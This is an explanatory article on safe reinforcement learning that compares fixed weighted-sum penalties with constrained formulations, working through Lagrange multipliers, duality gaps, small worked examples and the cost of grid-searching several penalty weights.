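# Safe reinforcement learning with several constraints: why weighted penalties are hard to tune, and the alternatives

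## The constrained problem and the weighted-sum penalty

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent also has to keep certain behaviour, such as collisions, speeding or harmful answers, below a limit. For each kind of unwanted behaviour, the simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward. A single penalty is often manageable, but several at once are much harder to set.

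In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) simulated a robot that has to reach a goal, stay out of lava and keep its battery charged, as a model for video-game characters. At every time step, the agent sets its speed along two axes and its turning speed, and chooses whether to jump and whether to recharge. It observes, among other things, its distance from the goal, its energy level and whether any of 25 points on the ground around it are lava. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, plus a small bonus for each step towards it and a small deduction for each step away. The designer also wants the agent to spend at most 1% of its time in lava and at most 1% below a minimum energy level. These demands make the goal harder to reach, because avoiding lava can mean a longer route and, in the larger of the two game worlds, the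 agent cannot move while it recharges.

### Return, cost and threshold

A policy, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In the robot's case it is a small neural network. The return of a policy is the total reward that it earns on average:

J_R(π) = E( Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t) )

R(s_t, a_t) is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t at step t, the sum runs over the steps of one attempt (an episode), and E is the average over many episodes. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

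A cost is a second signal, separate from the reward, that measures one unwanted behaviour. The robot's lava cost is 1 on every step that it spends in lava and 0 on every other step; its energy cost works the same way. With K such costs C_1 to C_K, the expected total J_k(π) has the same formula as the return, with C_k in place of R. Each cost has a threshold d_k, the most that the designer will accept, and a policy that meets every threshold is feasible. The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is the problem of finding the best feasible policy:

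maximise J_R(π) subject to J_k(π) ≤ d_k for k = 1, …, K

The standard reference for this formulation is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which covers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. Twenty years later, Ray, Achiam and Amodei called the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) the de facto standard for describing which policies are acceptable, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

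The threshold on a discounted sum is not a number that most people could guess. Roy and colleagues get round this by using only costs that are 0 or 1. Dividing the discounted sum by the sum of the discount weights then gives a frequency, the share of time that the agent spends misbehaving. With γ = 0.9, the value in their smaller world, the discount weights of a long episode add up to about 10, so "in lava at most 1% of the time" corresponds to a discounted threshold of about 0.1. (In practice they skip the discounting and take the plain average of the cost over a batch of recent steps.)

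The same formulation applies to language models, where the state is a prompt and the action is a whole answer. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes the best-known version, Safe RLHF, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model trained on people's judgements of helpfulness supplies the reward, and another trained on judgements of harmfulness supplies the cost. Training maximises average helpfulness while keeping average harmfulness at or below a threshold.

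### Limits on averages

Because J_k(π) is an average, a feasible policy can still exceed the limit in individual episodes, and sometimes the best feasible policy does. Suppose the robot can take a shortcut with four steps in lava or a slower detour with none, and the threshold allows an average of one lava step per episode. The best policy takes the shortcut in a quarter of episodes, chosen at random, and in each of those it spends four times the permitted average in lava. Roy and colleagues take the general result from Altman that some deterministic policy is always optimal without constraints, but in a CMDP the optimal policy may have to be random.

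A policy can meet a constraint on mean cost and still far exceed the budget in some episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but each of those ten episodes costs four times the budget. The paper also reports results for trained policies on simulated navigation tasks. On one task, constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm that builds the constraint into each update, had a mean cost of 19 against the budget of 25, but the worst tenth of its episodes cost 139 on average. Those figures average only three training runs, and the policies had hardly learned the task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms. The algorithms with high returns did not meet even the average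 constraint, with mean costs of 47 to 52.

The same thing can happen with language models, where a cost can be negative. If an answer with a cost above zero counts as unsafe and the constraint keeps the average cost at or below zero, an extremely harmless answer to one prompt can offset a harmful answer to another. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this pitfall "safety compensation".

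Ray and colleagues mention stricter constraints: limits on the probability of a large total cost, limits on the average over the worst outcomes, and separate limits for every state. Most constrained methods use plain averages, though, so a claim that a method "satisfies its constraints" usually means it does so on average.

### The weighted-sum penalty

The weighted-sum penalty replaces the constrained problem with a single new reward:

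R'(s, a) = R(s, a) − Σ w_k C_k(s, a)

Each weight w_k is a positive number that the designer fixes before training. For the robot, R' is the ordinary reward, minus w_lava on every step in lava and minus w_energy on every step with a low battery.

People often try a weighted penalty first because it gives one scalar reward, which is what an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm expects. Roy and colleagues point out that any existing policy optimisation method can maximise this reward, so the training code does not have to change. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* against fixed penalties for strict requirements, but they grant that these penalties are convenient across deep learning. Fixed penalties add no variables to optimise, need no special steps to keep the model feasible, assume only differentiability, and take about as much computation per training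 step as training without constraints. Ramirez and colleagues also accept that moderate tuning of the weights is sometimes good enough.

However, the thresholds d_k do not appear in R'. The designer began with "at most 1% of the time in lava" but now has to supply a number in different units, reward per step in lava.

### Requirements and trade-offs

A weight sets how much reward a policy loses for each violation, so violating a constraint can still be worthwhile if it gains more reward than it loses. Suppose that w_lava is 0.05 and the only way to the goal crosses ten steps of lava. Leaving aside discounting and the small progress bonuses, a policy that crosses the lava collects 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a policy that stays put collects nothing. Crossing is then the correct solution to the problem as the designer wrote it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test environments,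 gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. The alternative is to choose an acceptable collision rate and raise the fine until the car meets it.

Whether a weight suits a cost therefore depends on what the cost measures. If a flat battery only means that somebody has to walk over and plug the robot in, a designer can reasonably decide how much lost time that is worth and express the judgement as a weight. When lava would destroy the robot, the designer has a limit in mind, and faster trips do not make up for exceeding it. Ramirez and colleagues make roughly this distinction, with penalties for soft preferences and quantities that have no clear threshold, and constraints for non-negotiable requirements. They add that a hard limit on a mere preference can set a sharper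 boundary than the problem warrants.

The two also differ once the agent's costs are below their thresholds. In the constrained problem, reducing a cost further doesn't improve the objective, so the agent can focus on the task, whereas a weighted sum still rewards each further reduction at the same rate.

The Safe RLHF formula combines a threshold on harmfulness with a fixed-weight penalty that discourages the model from drifting too far from its starting point. The fixed weight seems right for drift, since nobody has a firm view of how much is acceptable.

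Ramirez and colleagues also argue that thresholds make developers more accountable than weights do. If a developer loosens a threshold, anyone who reads the specification can see it. Lowering a weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. This argument seems fair when someone outside the project has to check the result, and less important for a game character.

Constraints still require human judgement because people have to choose the thresholds, which can be difficult for an arbitrary cost. Roy and colleagues cite earlier researchers who first trained an agent without constraints to learn what range of costs was typical. Ray and colleagues address a more basic objection, that a badly designed cost function gives an unsafe agent under either formulation, so constraints only move the specification problem elsewhere. They reply that people can learn cost functions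 from human data, just as they learn rewards. They also conjecture that a cost such as "do not physically strike a human" should carry over from one task to the next.

### How the sum enters training

Most of the algorithms in this field improve a policy by following a gradient. The policy network has adjustable parameters, θ, and the policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to θ raises the return fastest. To estimate it, the algorithm needs to know which of the actions that it sampled were good ones. That is the job of the advantage:

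A_R(s, a) = Q_R(s, a) − V_R(s)

Q_R(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. V_R(s) is the expected return from the same state when the policy picks the action as well. A positive advantage therefore means that the action did better than the policy's own average in that state. The policy gradient, in the form that Lim and Yoo (2026), in *LOCU*, use for problems with several constraints, is

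∇J_R = 1/(1 − γ) · E( ∇ log π(a | s) · A_R(s, a) )

The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the change to the parameters that makes action a more likely in state s. The formula multiplies this change by the advantage and averages the result over the states and actions the policy visits, so good actions become more likely and bad ones less likely. The factor in front affects only the length of the step. Algorithms cannot compute the average exactly, so they estimate it from a batch of sampled steps, and the estimate varies from batch to batch.

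Each cost has its own gradient. Lim and Yoo obtain it by replacing R with C_k throughout, which gives a cost advantage A_k and a direction ∇J_k in which that cost rises fastest. The algorithm lowers the cost by moving in the opposite direction.

The weighted sum combines these gradients very simply. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so as long as the reward and the costs share one discount factor, the return under R' is J_R − Σ w_k J_k. The weights are constants, and differentiation leaves them where they are:

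∇J_R' = ∇J_R − Σ w_k ∇J_k

The advantages combine in the same way, into A_R − Σ w_k A_k. Suppose a step into lava shortens the robot's route, with a reward advantage of +0.2, a lava-cost advantage of +0.5 and an energy-cost advantage of −0.1. With both weights at 1, the combined advantage is 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.2, and training makes the step less likely. If the designer lowers w_lava to 0.2, the combined advantage becomes 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.1 = +0.2, and training makes the step more likely. With fixed weights, the designer's limits d_k don't affect any update, even if the penalty is written as w_k(J_k − d_k), because each d_k is a constant and its gradient is zero.

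The weighted sum creates three difficulties. First, the weights are hard to find. Ray and colleagues note that no formula turns a safety specification into the right trade-off before training, and with several costs the designer has to choose all the weights together. Second, a weight multiplies the sampling error in a cost's gradient along with the gradient itself. *CSPO* (2026) warns that large coefficients can amplify the variance of the gradient when the penalty is on the amount by which a cost exceeds its limit. Third, the policy moves only along the sum of the weighted gradients, so if one of them is much longer than the rest, the sum points almost entirely in its direction.

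## What a penalty weight controls, and when no weight works

A penalty weight sets how much reward the robot loses per unit of cost, and that amount is the same whether the robot spends 0.1% of its time in lava or 40%. Designers usually know the limit they want, but not the weight that would enforce it. In a harder version of the robot task, Roy and colleagues add a third requirement, that the robot look at a marker 90% of the time. Turning the three limits into three weights takes knowledge the designer doesn't have yet, such as how much longer the route around the lava is. If a weight is too low, the robot ignores the requirement, and if it is too high, the robot is distracted from its task.

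Ramirez and colleagues argue that a poorly chosen weight makes training solve the wrong problem, because a weight sets a trade-off rather than a constraint level. The right weight also depends on the scale of the reward. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, each weight must also be multiplied by ten to produce the same behaviour, while a constraint such as "at most 1% of the time in lava" doesn't need to change.

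### The right weight

Let P(d_1, …, d_K) be the best return any policy can achieve within the thresholds d_1 to d_K. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) calls P the perturbation function because it shows how the best return changes as the thresholds shift. The optimal Lagrange multiplier for a constraint is the slope of P with respect to that constraint's threshold, which is the return gained per unit of loosening. Suppose that raising the lava allowance from 1% to 2% of the time would increase the best return by 0.03. The multiplier is then about 0.03 / 0.01 = 3. A threshold that the best policy would meet anyway, with room to spare, has a multiplier of zero.

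Ramirez and colleagues note that even in well-behaved problems, a fixed penalty gives a satisfactory solution only if its weights are close to these multipliers. But the slope of P depends on the best return at and near the designer's thresholds, so finding the multipliers means solving the constrained problem first. Paternain and colleagues say that tuning the weights can be as hard as solving the reinforcement learning problem itself, even for an expert. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) add that tuning is hard because good weights depend on how actions change the state of the world, which the agent doesn't know before training.

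### An example with three actions

A problem with a single decision is small enough to solve by hand. The agent chooses one of three actions, x, y or z, and the episode ends. Cost 1 must average at most 0.3, and cost 2 at most 0.2.

| Action | Reward | Cost 1 | Cost 2 | Score under the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − w_1 |
| y | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 − w_2 |
| z | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

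Only x incurs cost 1, so the average of cost 1 is the probability of x, and the average of cost 2 is the probability of y. Both x and y earn more reward than z, so the best feasible policy uses up both allowances, choosing x with probability 0.3, y with 0.2 and z with the remaining 0.5. Its return is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.56.

An agent that maximises the penalised reward instead takes the highest-scoring action every time. With both weights at 0.7, the scores for x, y and z are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, so the agent always picks x, and cost 1 averages 1 against a limit of 0.3. With weights of 0.9 and 0.7, the scores are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so the agent always picks z. This meets both limits, but the return of 0.2 is little more than a third of what the limits allow. If the designer keeps w_2 at 0.7 and raises w_1 slowly, cost 1 stays at 1 until w_1 reaches 0.8, then drops to 0 without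 settling at 0.3.

All three actions tie only at the weights (0.8, 0.6). These are the optimal multipliers, since each equals the return gained per unit its limit is loosened. Loosening the limit on cost 1 by 0.01 lets the agent pick x instead of z in one more episode out of a hundred, which raises the return by 0.008, or 0.8 per unit. The same calculation for cost 2 gives 0.6. Knowing the exact multipliers still doesn't solve the problem, because every action then scores 0.2, and so does every policy. The mix of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 maximises the penalised reward, but so does always picking x, which breaks a limit, and always picking z, which leaves both allowances unused. Training on the penalised reward therefore doesn't favour the mix over the other policies.

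The multipliers also don't depend on the exact limits, as long as both limits are positive and add up to less than 1. They are 0.8 and 0.6 whether the limits are 0.3 and 0.2 or 0.1 and 0.1. Once the limits add up to more than 1, the multipliers jump. Suppose the designer keeps the limit on cost 1 at 0.3 but loosens the limit on cost 2 from 0.2 to 0.8. The best policy now picks x with probability 0.3 and y with probability 0.7, and never picks z, so any extra use of x replaces y instead of z. The multiplier for cost 1 therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.2, even though its limit hasn't changed.

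### The same example with a softmax policy

The sudden jumps come from exact maximisation. Neural network policies for discrete actions usually end in a softmax, a formula that turns scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(score(a) / τ) / Σ_b exp(score(b) / τ)

The sum runs over all the actions. The temperature τ controls how random the policy is. Near zero, the policy almost always takes the top-scoring action, and at high values it chooses evenly among the actions. In a one-step problem, this policy is the best one when the training objective includes a bonus of τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, use the bonus to break ties when several policies maximise the penalised return for given weights. With the bonus, there is exactly one maximiser.

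Let τ be 0.1. For the desired mix, the ratio of x to z has to be 0.3 / 0.5 and the ratio of y to z has to be 0.2 / 0.5. Solving for the weights gives

w_1 = 0.8 + 0.1 · ln(0.5 / 0.3) ≈ 0.851

w_2 = 0.6 + 0.1 · ln(0.5 / 0.2) ≈ 0.692

A pair of fixed weights now produces exactly the behaviour the designer wanted, but it isn't easy to find. Suppose the designer has w_2 right but sets w_1 to 0.7. The probabilities of x, y and z become about 0.66, 0.10 and 0.24. Cost 1 is more than twice its limit. Cost 2 has halved, although its weight didn't change, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and the extra choices of x come partly from y. If the designer notices the unused allowance for cost 2 and lowers w_2, that will also change how often the agent picks x.

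The weights also need to be accurate. Near the desired mix, raising w_1 by 0.01 lowers cost 1 by about 0.021 and raises cost 2 by about 0.006. To keep cost 1 within 0.01 of its limit, the designer must set w_1 to within about 0.005 of the correct value. At a temperature of 0.01, the policy is ten times as sensitive, so this margin shrinks tenfold. A higher temperature widens the margin, but in a larger problem it also rewards the agent for acting randomly in situations where randomness is useless.

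### A problem where no weight works

Ramirez and colleagues set out the conditions that justify a fixed penalty. They write their problems as minimisation, with f for the quantity to minimise (in machine learning, the loss) and g for the constrained quantity. The conditions are that f and g are both convex, which for a function of one variable means that its graph curves upwards or runs straight, that the best feasible point is not at the edge of the permitted range, and that a multiplier exists there. If the penalty weight equals that multiplier, the best feasible point also minimises the weighted sum. This is because the gradient of f plus the multiplier times the gradient of g is zero at that point, and the weighted sum is convex, so its gradient is zero only where it is at its lowest. If f is strictly convex, meaning that its graph has no straight stretches, the best feasible point is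 the only minimiser.

Deep learning problems are rarely convex, and without convexity the argument can fail completely. Ramirez and colleagues show this with an example adapted from blog posts by Degrave and Korshunova. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos x, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε lies between 0 and 1. As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best feasible x is the largest, x = arcsin ε. With ε = 0.5, that is π/6, about 0.524, where cos x is 0.866.

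The penalised version minimises cos x + c · sin x for a fixed weight c. Its second derivative, −cos x − c · sin x, is negative throughout the interval, so the graph curves downwards and its lowest point must be at one of the two ends. The value is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and the constraint fails. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is 0 but cos x is 1, its worst value in the range. At c = 1 the two ends tie, so no weight gives π/6.

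The correct multiplier doesn't help either. It is ε / √(1 − ε²), or about 0.577 when ε = 0.5. With that weight the gradient is zero at the right answer, π/6, but the graph curves downwards, so this is the maximum and therefore the worst point available. The penalised value there is 1.155, compared with 1 at one end of the interval and 0.577 at the other.

### Trade-off curves and convex envelopes

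We can see why this fails by plotting each possible x as a point, with the constrained quantity sin x on the horizontal axis and the objective cos x on the vertical axis. The points form a quarter circle that runs from (0, 1) down to (1, 0) and bulges away from the origin. All points with the same penalised value lie on a straight line of slope −c. Minimising the weighted sum therefore means sliding such a line up from below until it first touches the curve. Whatever its slope, the line first touches the curve at an end, or at both ends when c = 1.

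A string stretched tightly underneath the trade-off curve, from one end to the other, traces the convex envelope, which is the highest convex curve that never rises above the trade-off curve. Ramirez and colleagues, citing a textbook on multi-criteria optimisation, explain that a weighted sum can reach only the points of the trade-off curve that lie on this envelope. If the curve bulges above the envelope at the required level, no fixed weight gives the constrained solution. The constrained formulation can reach points on the bulge because its solution is the lowest point of the curve on or to the left of the vertical line sin x = ε. A designer cannot easily test for a bulge in advance, because that requires knowing the curve around the threshold, and hence solving the constrained problem.

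The penalty fails less severely in the three-action example. The best trade-offs there lie on a flat surface, P = 0.2 + 0.8 d_1 + 0.6 d_2, for d_1 + d_2 ≤ 1. The vertical axis is now reward, which the agent maximizes, so the plane comes down from above. At the weights (0.8, 0.6), it touches the whole surface at once, so the desired mix maximizes the penalized reward, but so does every other mix on the surface.

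### Zero duality gap

The trade-off curves of constrained Markov decision processes don't have bulges, because their policies can be random and their limits apply to averages. In the sine and cosine problem, a fair coin toss between x = 0 and x = π/2 gives an average sin x of 0.5, exactly at the limit. The average cos x is also 0.5, much better than the 0.866 of the best single choice. These averages are the midpoint of the straight line joining the two ends of the curve. Randomising can reach every point between that line and the curve.

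Paternain and colleagues proved the general result. It concerns the Lagrangian, which is the penalised return with the thresholds put back in:

L(π, w) = J_R(π) − Σ w_k (J_k(π) − d_k)

If no weight is negative, the maximum of L over all policies is at least the best feasible return, because a feasible policy has J_k ≤ d_k and the penalty terms therefore never lower its score. Each choice of weights thus gives an upper bound on that return. The dual problem is to find the weights that give the lowest bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the best feasible return. In the three-action example, the weights (0.8, 0.6) give a bound of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.56, which equals the best feasible return, so the gap is zero. The sine and cosine problem is a minimisation, so its bounds lie below the solution. With ε = 0.5 and no coin, the best bound is 0.5 and the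 solution is 0.866, a gap of 0.366.

Under the theorem, every constrained Markov decision process has a duality gap of zero if the rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy meets every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). The proof describes a policy by its occupation measure, which records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. The return and the costs are weighted averages over this measure. Any blend of two policies' occupation measures is itself the occupation measure of some policy, whose return and costs are the same blend of the original two policies' returns and costs. The perturbation function P therefore never falls below the straight line between any two of its points, which rules out a bulge. This result isn't obvious, because the return is not a concave function of the policy itself.

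Paternain and colleagues conclude that varying the weights produces the same set of best trade-offs as varying the thresholds, so the constrained and penalised problems are equivalent. This seems to suggest that a designer with the right weights could drop the constraints and train as usual.

### Equal values, different policies

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues showed two years later that this doesn't follow. A zero gap means that the best feasible return equals the lowest bound, but the designer needs a feasible policy. Every optimal policy of the constrained problem also maximises the penalised return at the optimal multipliers, but other policies may maximise it too, and those can break the constraints.

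The paper's example is a monitoring task with three places, R_0, R_1 and R_2. From R_0 the agent must move to R_1 or R_2, and from either it can stay or go back to R_0. It must spend at least a third of its time in R_1, at least a third in R_2, and otherwise as much as possible in R_0. The solution is to choose between the two options with equal probability at every step, which gives each place exactly a third of the time.

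Suppose the requirements are replaced with fixed bonuses w_1 and w_2 for time in R_1 and R_2, alongside a reward of 1 for time in R_0. (A bonus for a wanted behaviour works like a penalty for its absence.) If both bonuses are below 1, the agent returns to R_0 at every opportunity and spends half of its time there, which leaves too little for the other two places. If w_1 is above 1 and larger than w_2, the agent goes to R_1 and stays there, and a large w_2 likewise keeps it in R_2. If both bonuses are 1, every place gives the same reward, so every policy maximises it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call it a tautology that the optimal policy is one of these, since the weights don't help to find it.

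They expect such ties to be widespread. The penalised problem is unconstrained, so it always has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic. If the constrained problem has only random solutions, the penalised problem must therefore have at least two maximisers at the optimal multipliers, one deterministic and one random. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) had already made the same argument, with an analogy to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy wins equally often against an opponent who picks each move with equal probability, but only an even mix is safe once the opponent can change tactics. In the constrained problem, the weights correspond to the opponent. A solution must maximise the penalised return and also leave no way to lower the Lagrangian by changing the weights, but training with fixed weights enforces only the first condition. *Reward is enough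 for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) places constrained problems in a wider class of goals that no fixed reward on states and actions can express.

These results concern exact maximisation. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues agree that the optimal multipliers give the optimal policy when the penalised problem has only one maximiser, and the softmax example shows how an entropy bonus can make the maximiser unique. Suitable weights may therefore exist for a policy trained with such a bonus, but they can lie in a very narrow range. When several policies tie, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep changing the weights while the agent runs, so that it switches between policies and meets its limits over time.

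### Deterministic and restricted policies

The zero gap depends on the agent being free to act at random, which people don't always want. The 2020 blog post gives the example of a website that chooses at random what each customer sees, and raises the question of who could explain or account for the result. In the three-action example, only z meets both limits on its own, so a deterministic agent earns 0.2 instead of 0.56.

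Restricting the agent to deterministic policies also brings the bulge back. Add a fourth action, v, with reward 0.4, cost 1 of 0.2 and cost 2 of 0.1. It meets both limits and earns twice as much as z, so it is the best deterministic choice. Picking x, y and z with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 has the same average costs as v and earns 0.42. For any choice of weights, this mix scores 0.02 more than v, so at least one of x, y and z must also score more than v, and a penalised agent never picks v.

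How much reward a deterministic policy loses depends on the problem. In the blog post's two-state example, only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the right earns 1 on both the reward and a second signal, whose average must not fall below zero. An agent that starts on the left can stay, which scores 0 on both, or move right, which earns a reward of 1 but scores −1 on the second signal. If the agent starts on the left three times out of four, the best policy stays there with probability 2/3 and has an average reward of 0.5. The only feasible deterministic policy always stays there and averages 0.25. The post also includes a proof that checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large problem.

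With a single constraint, the optimal policy needs very little randomness. *Duty-Cycled RSU Sleep Scheduling for Green V2I Corridors* (2026), an engineering study of roadside transmitters, cites Beutler and Ross's classic result that the best policy under one average-cost constraint randomises between two deterministic policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) states that the policy needs to be random in at most one state. It also notes that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action and then takes the best one, produces deterministic policies and so cannot solve these problems.

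One way to randomise is to draw a deterministic policy at the start and keep to it. Lu and colleagues warn about a similar practice, in which an algorithm saves all the policies from its training run and a user draws one at random. The constraints then hold on average over the draw, but the user's policy may violate them badly. In the three-action example, three users out of ten would have an agent that always picks x.

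Neural networks restrict policies in a less visible way, since a network of a given size and form can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that this costs little if the network is flexible enough. Let δ be the largest error in the action probabilities of any state, added up over the actions, when the network imitates any policy as closely as it can. The optimum of the dual problem then falls short of the best return by at most

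(B_0 + B Σ λ_k) · δ / (1 − γ)

B_0 and B are bounds on the size of the reward and of the costs, and the λ_k are the optimal multipliers for slightly tighter constraints. At a discount factor of 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the error by 100, so the guarantee is weak for long tasks unless δ is tiny. Paternain and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where the agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they computed the best policy exactly for each set of weights, the gap nearly disappeared. When they made the policy treat blocks of neighbouring squares as one, the gap grew, and with the largest blocks the agent couldn't learn the task.

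Softmax policies that store a separate number for each state and action are flexible enough. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) proves that they can come arbitrarily close to any policy that doesn't change over time, including deterministic ones. Policies for continuous actions are often not flexible enough. Paternain and colleagues concede that the network usually outputs only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. If an obstacle is straight ahead, such a policy can't choose randomly between steering left and right without sometimes steering straight at it.

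A duality gap can also appear when the designer is uncertain about the transition probabilities and wants the constraint to hold in the worst case over a range of them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example with a positive gap, which closes when the range shrinks to a single value. The worst case can differ between policies, so blending two policies no longer blends their returns and costs in the same proportions, and the argument for a zero gap fails.

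## The cost of searching for several weights

Even when suitable weights exist, a designer usually has to find them by training agents and measuring what they do. The simplest systematic method is a grid search, which trains an agent for every combination of a few candidate values. With n values for each of K weights, a grid search takes n^K training runs. At seven values per weight, that is 7 runs for one weight, 49 for two, 343 for three and 16,807 for five.

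Training each combination of weights with several random seeds multiplies the number of runs. The seed determines the network's starting parameters and the agent's random exploration, and two runs that differ only in their seed can produce quite different policies. To distinguish a good setting from a lucky run, a designer might train five agents per combination, which requires 1,715 runs for three weights.

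Robot rewards often have far more than three terms. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) cites earlier work that used 16 terms and 11 distinct hand-picked values. Testing every combination of just three candidates for each value would take 177,147 runs, so people tune such rewards by hand, which is also hard. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Booth and colleagues that tuning as few as four weights is surprisingly difficult, even in problems small enough to list every state in a table.

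### Grid searches on the robot task

Roy and colleagues ran three grid searches on their navigation task. In the first, the robot only had to keep the marker in view 90% of the time. The second search added the 1% limit on time in lava, and the third added the 1% limit on time with low energy. They tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. For every combination, they trained one agent for 3 million steps and tested it on 1,000 episodes.

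| Requirements | Training runs | Total steps | Runs that met the limits and did the task well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | 21 million | Several, with weights from 0.1 to 2 |
| Marker, lava | 49 | 147 million | 2 |
| Marker, lava, energy | 343 | 1.03 billion | 0 |

In the first search, all seven weights met the marker requirement, and the largest ones only made navigation worse. In the second, all but two agents broke a limit or navigated badly. The two exceptions used the weight pairs (0.10, 2.0) and (0.25, 1.0), so each successful value of one weight worked with only one of the seven values of the other. A designer who fixed the first weight at any of the other five values and then tuned the second would have found no successful pair on this grid.

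The fall from several successes to none is only partly due to K. The second search was harder as well as larger, because lava often lies on the way to the goal, whereas looking at a marker hardly interferes with reaching it. With three easy requirements, many combinations might have worked. Each combination was also tested with only one agent, so a few settings that usually work may have failed by chance.

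The third task can be solved, however. In later experiments, Roy and colleagues trained agents whose weights adjust automatically, and these agents reached the goal while meeting five limits at once, including the three in this task. They trained for 10 million steps, so longer training might have turned some of the 343 failures into successes.

### Good weights between the grid points

A grid search can miss the acceptable weights because it tests only the points on the grid, and the previous section showed how narrow the acceptable range can be. Suppose a weight is acceptable anywhere between w and 1.2w. Seven values spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10 are each about 2.15 times the one before. If w is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale, the chance that one of the seven values is acceptable is about 24%. For two weights with independent ranges of this width, the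 chance that any of the 49 combinations works is about 6%, and for three weights it is just over 1%. To be sure of finding an acceptable combination, the designer would need 27 values per weight, or 19,683 runs for three weights.

Ramirez and colleagues give an example of a grid that misses a suitable weight, taken from supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples instead of trial and error. They trained a simple classifier on 400 points and required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. They then tried 20 penalty weights, zero and 19 others from 0.0001 to 100, with the same 2.15-fold spacing. The average probability was 54% at a weight of 1 and 75% at the next value, 2.15. The second model met the requirement, but its accuracy was only 74%, compared with 84% for a model trained to meet the 70% limit exactly. Ramirez and colleagues concede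 that a finer sweep between 1 and 2.15 might well find a suitable weight. That sweep takes little compute for one weight, but with several, a designer has to repeat it for each combination of the other weights.

### Seven runs for one weight

With one weight, a designer can do better than a grid by using bisection. The designer finds one weight that is too low and one that is too high, tries a value between them, and keeps the half of the range that still contains the target. Ramirez and colleagues replicated an earlier experiment of this kind, also in supervised learning. A small network had to recognise handwritten digits with at most 50% of its connections active, and the penalty was a weight times the share of active connections.

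A weight of 0.001 left 84.5% of the connections active, and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. Five bisection steps on a logarithmic scale then gave 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and 50.5%, the last at a weight of 0.221. The search stopped there because it allowed an error of one percentage point, although 50.5% is slightly over the limit. The search took seven training runs in total.

Ramirez and colleagues add that going well below the limit reduces performance. Their results hardly show this, since the network with 25.3% of its connections had the same training accuracy, 99.97%, as the one with 84.5%. On this task, a designer who cared only about the limit and training accuracy could have stopped at the second run. The search matters more when going well below the limit hurts performance, as it did for the classifier.

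Bisection also relies on the cost falling steadily as its weight rises. In reinforcement learning, a noisy measurement can send the search into the wrong half of the range. When the cost jumps from well above the limit to well below it, as in the three-action example, bisection finds the weight at which the jump occurs but not one that brings the cost to the limit.

Searching for several weights takes many more runs, because changing one weight changes the right value of the others. A designer could nest the searches, running a new bisection on the first weight for every trial value of the second. If each bisection tries seven values, two weights take 49 runs and three take 343, as many as in the robot grids. This would give more precise weights than the grid, but the number of runs would still grow exponentially with K.

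### Why old weights seldom fit a new problem

Ramirez and colleagues argue that designers usually can't offset the effort of searching by reusing the result, partly because the reward and the costs may all have different units.

Changing the simulator's time step is enough to make a weight need retuning. If a new version runs twice as many steps per second, each second in lava incurs twice the penalty, while the reward for reaching the goal is still 1. Ignoring discounting, the designer has to halve w_lava to keep the same trade-off, but doesn't have to change the 1% limit.

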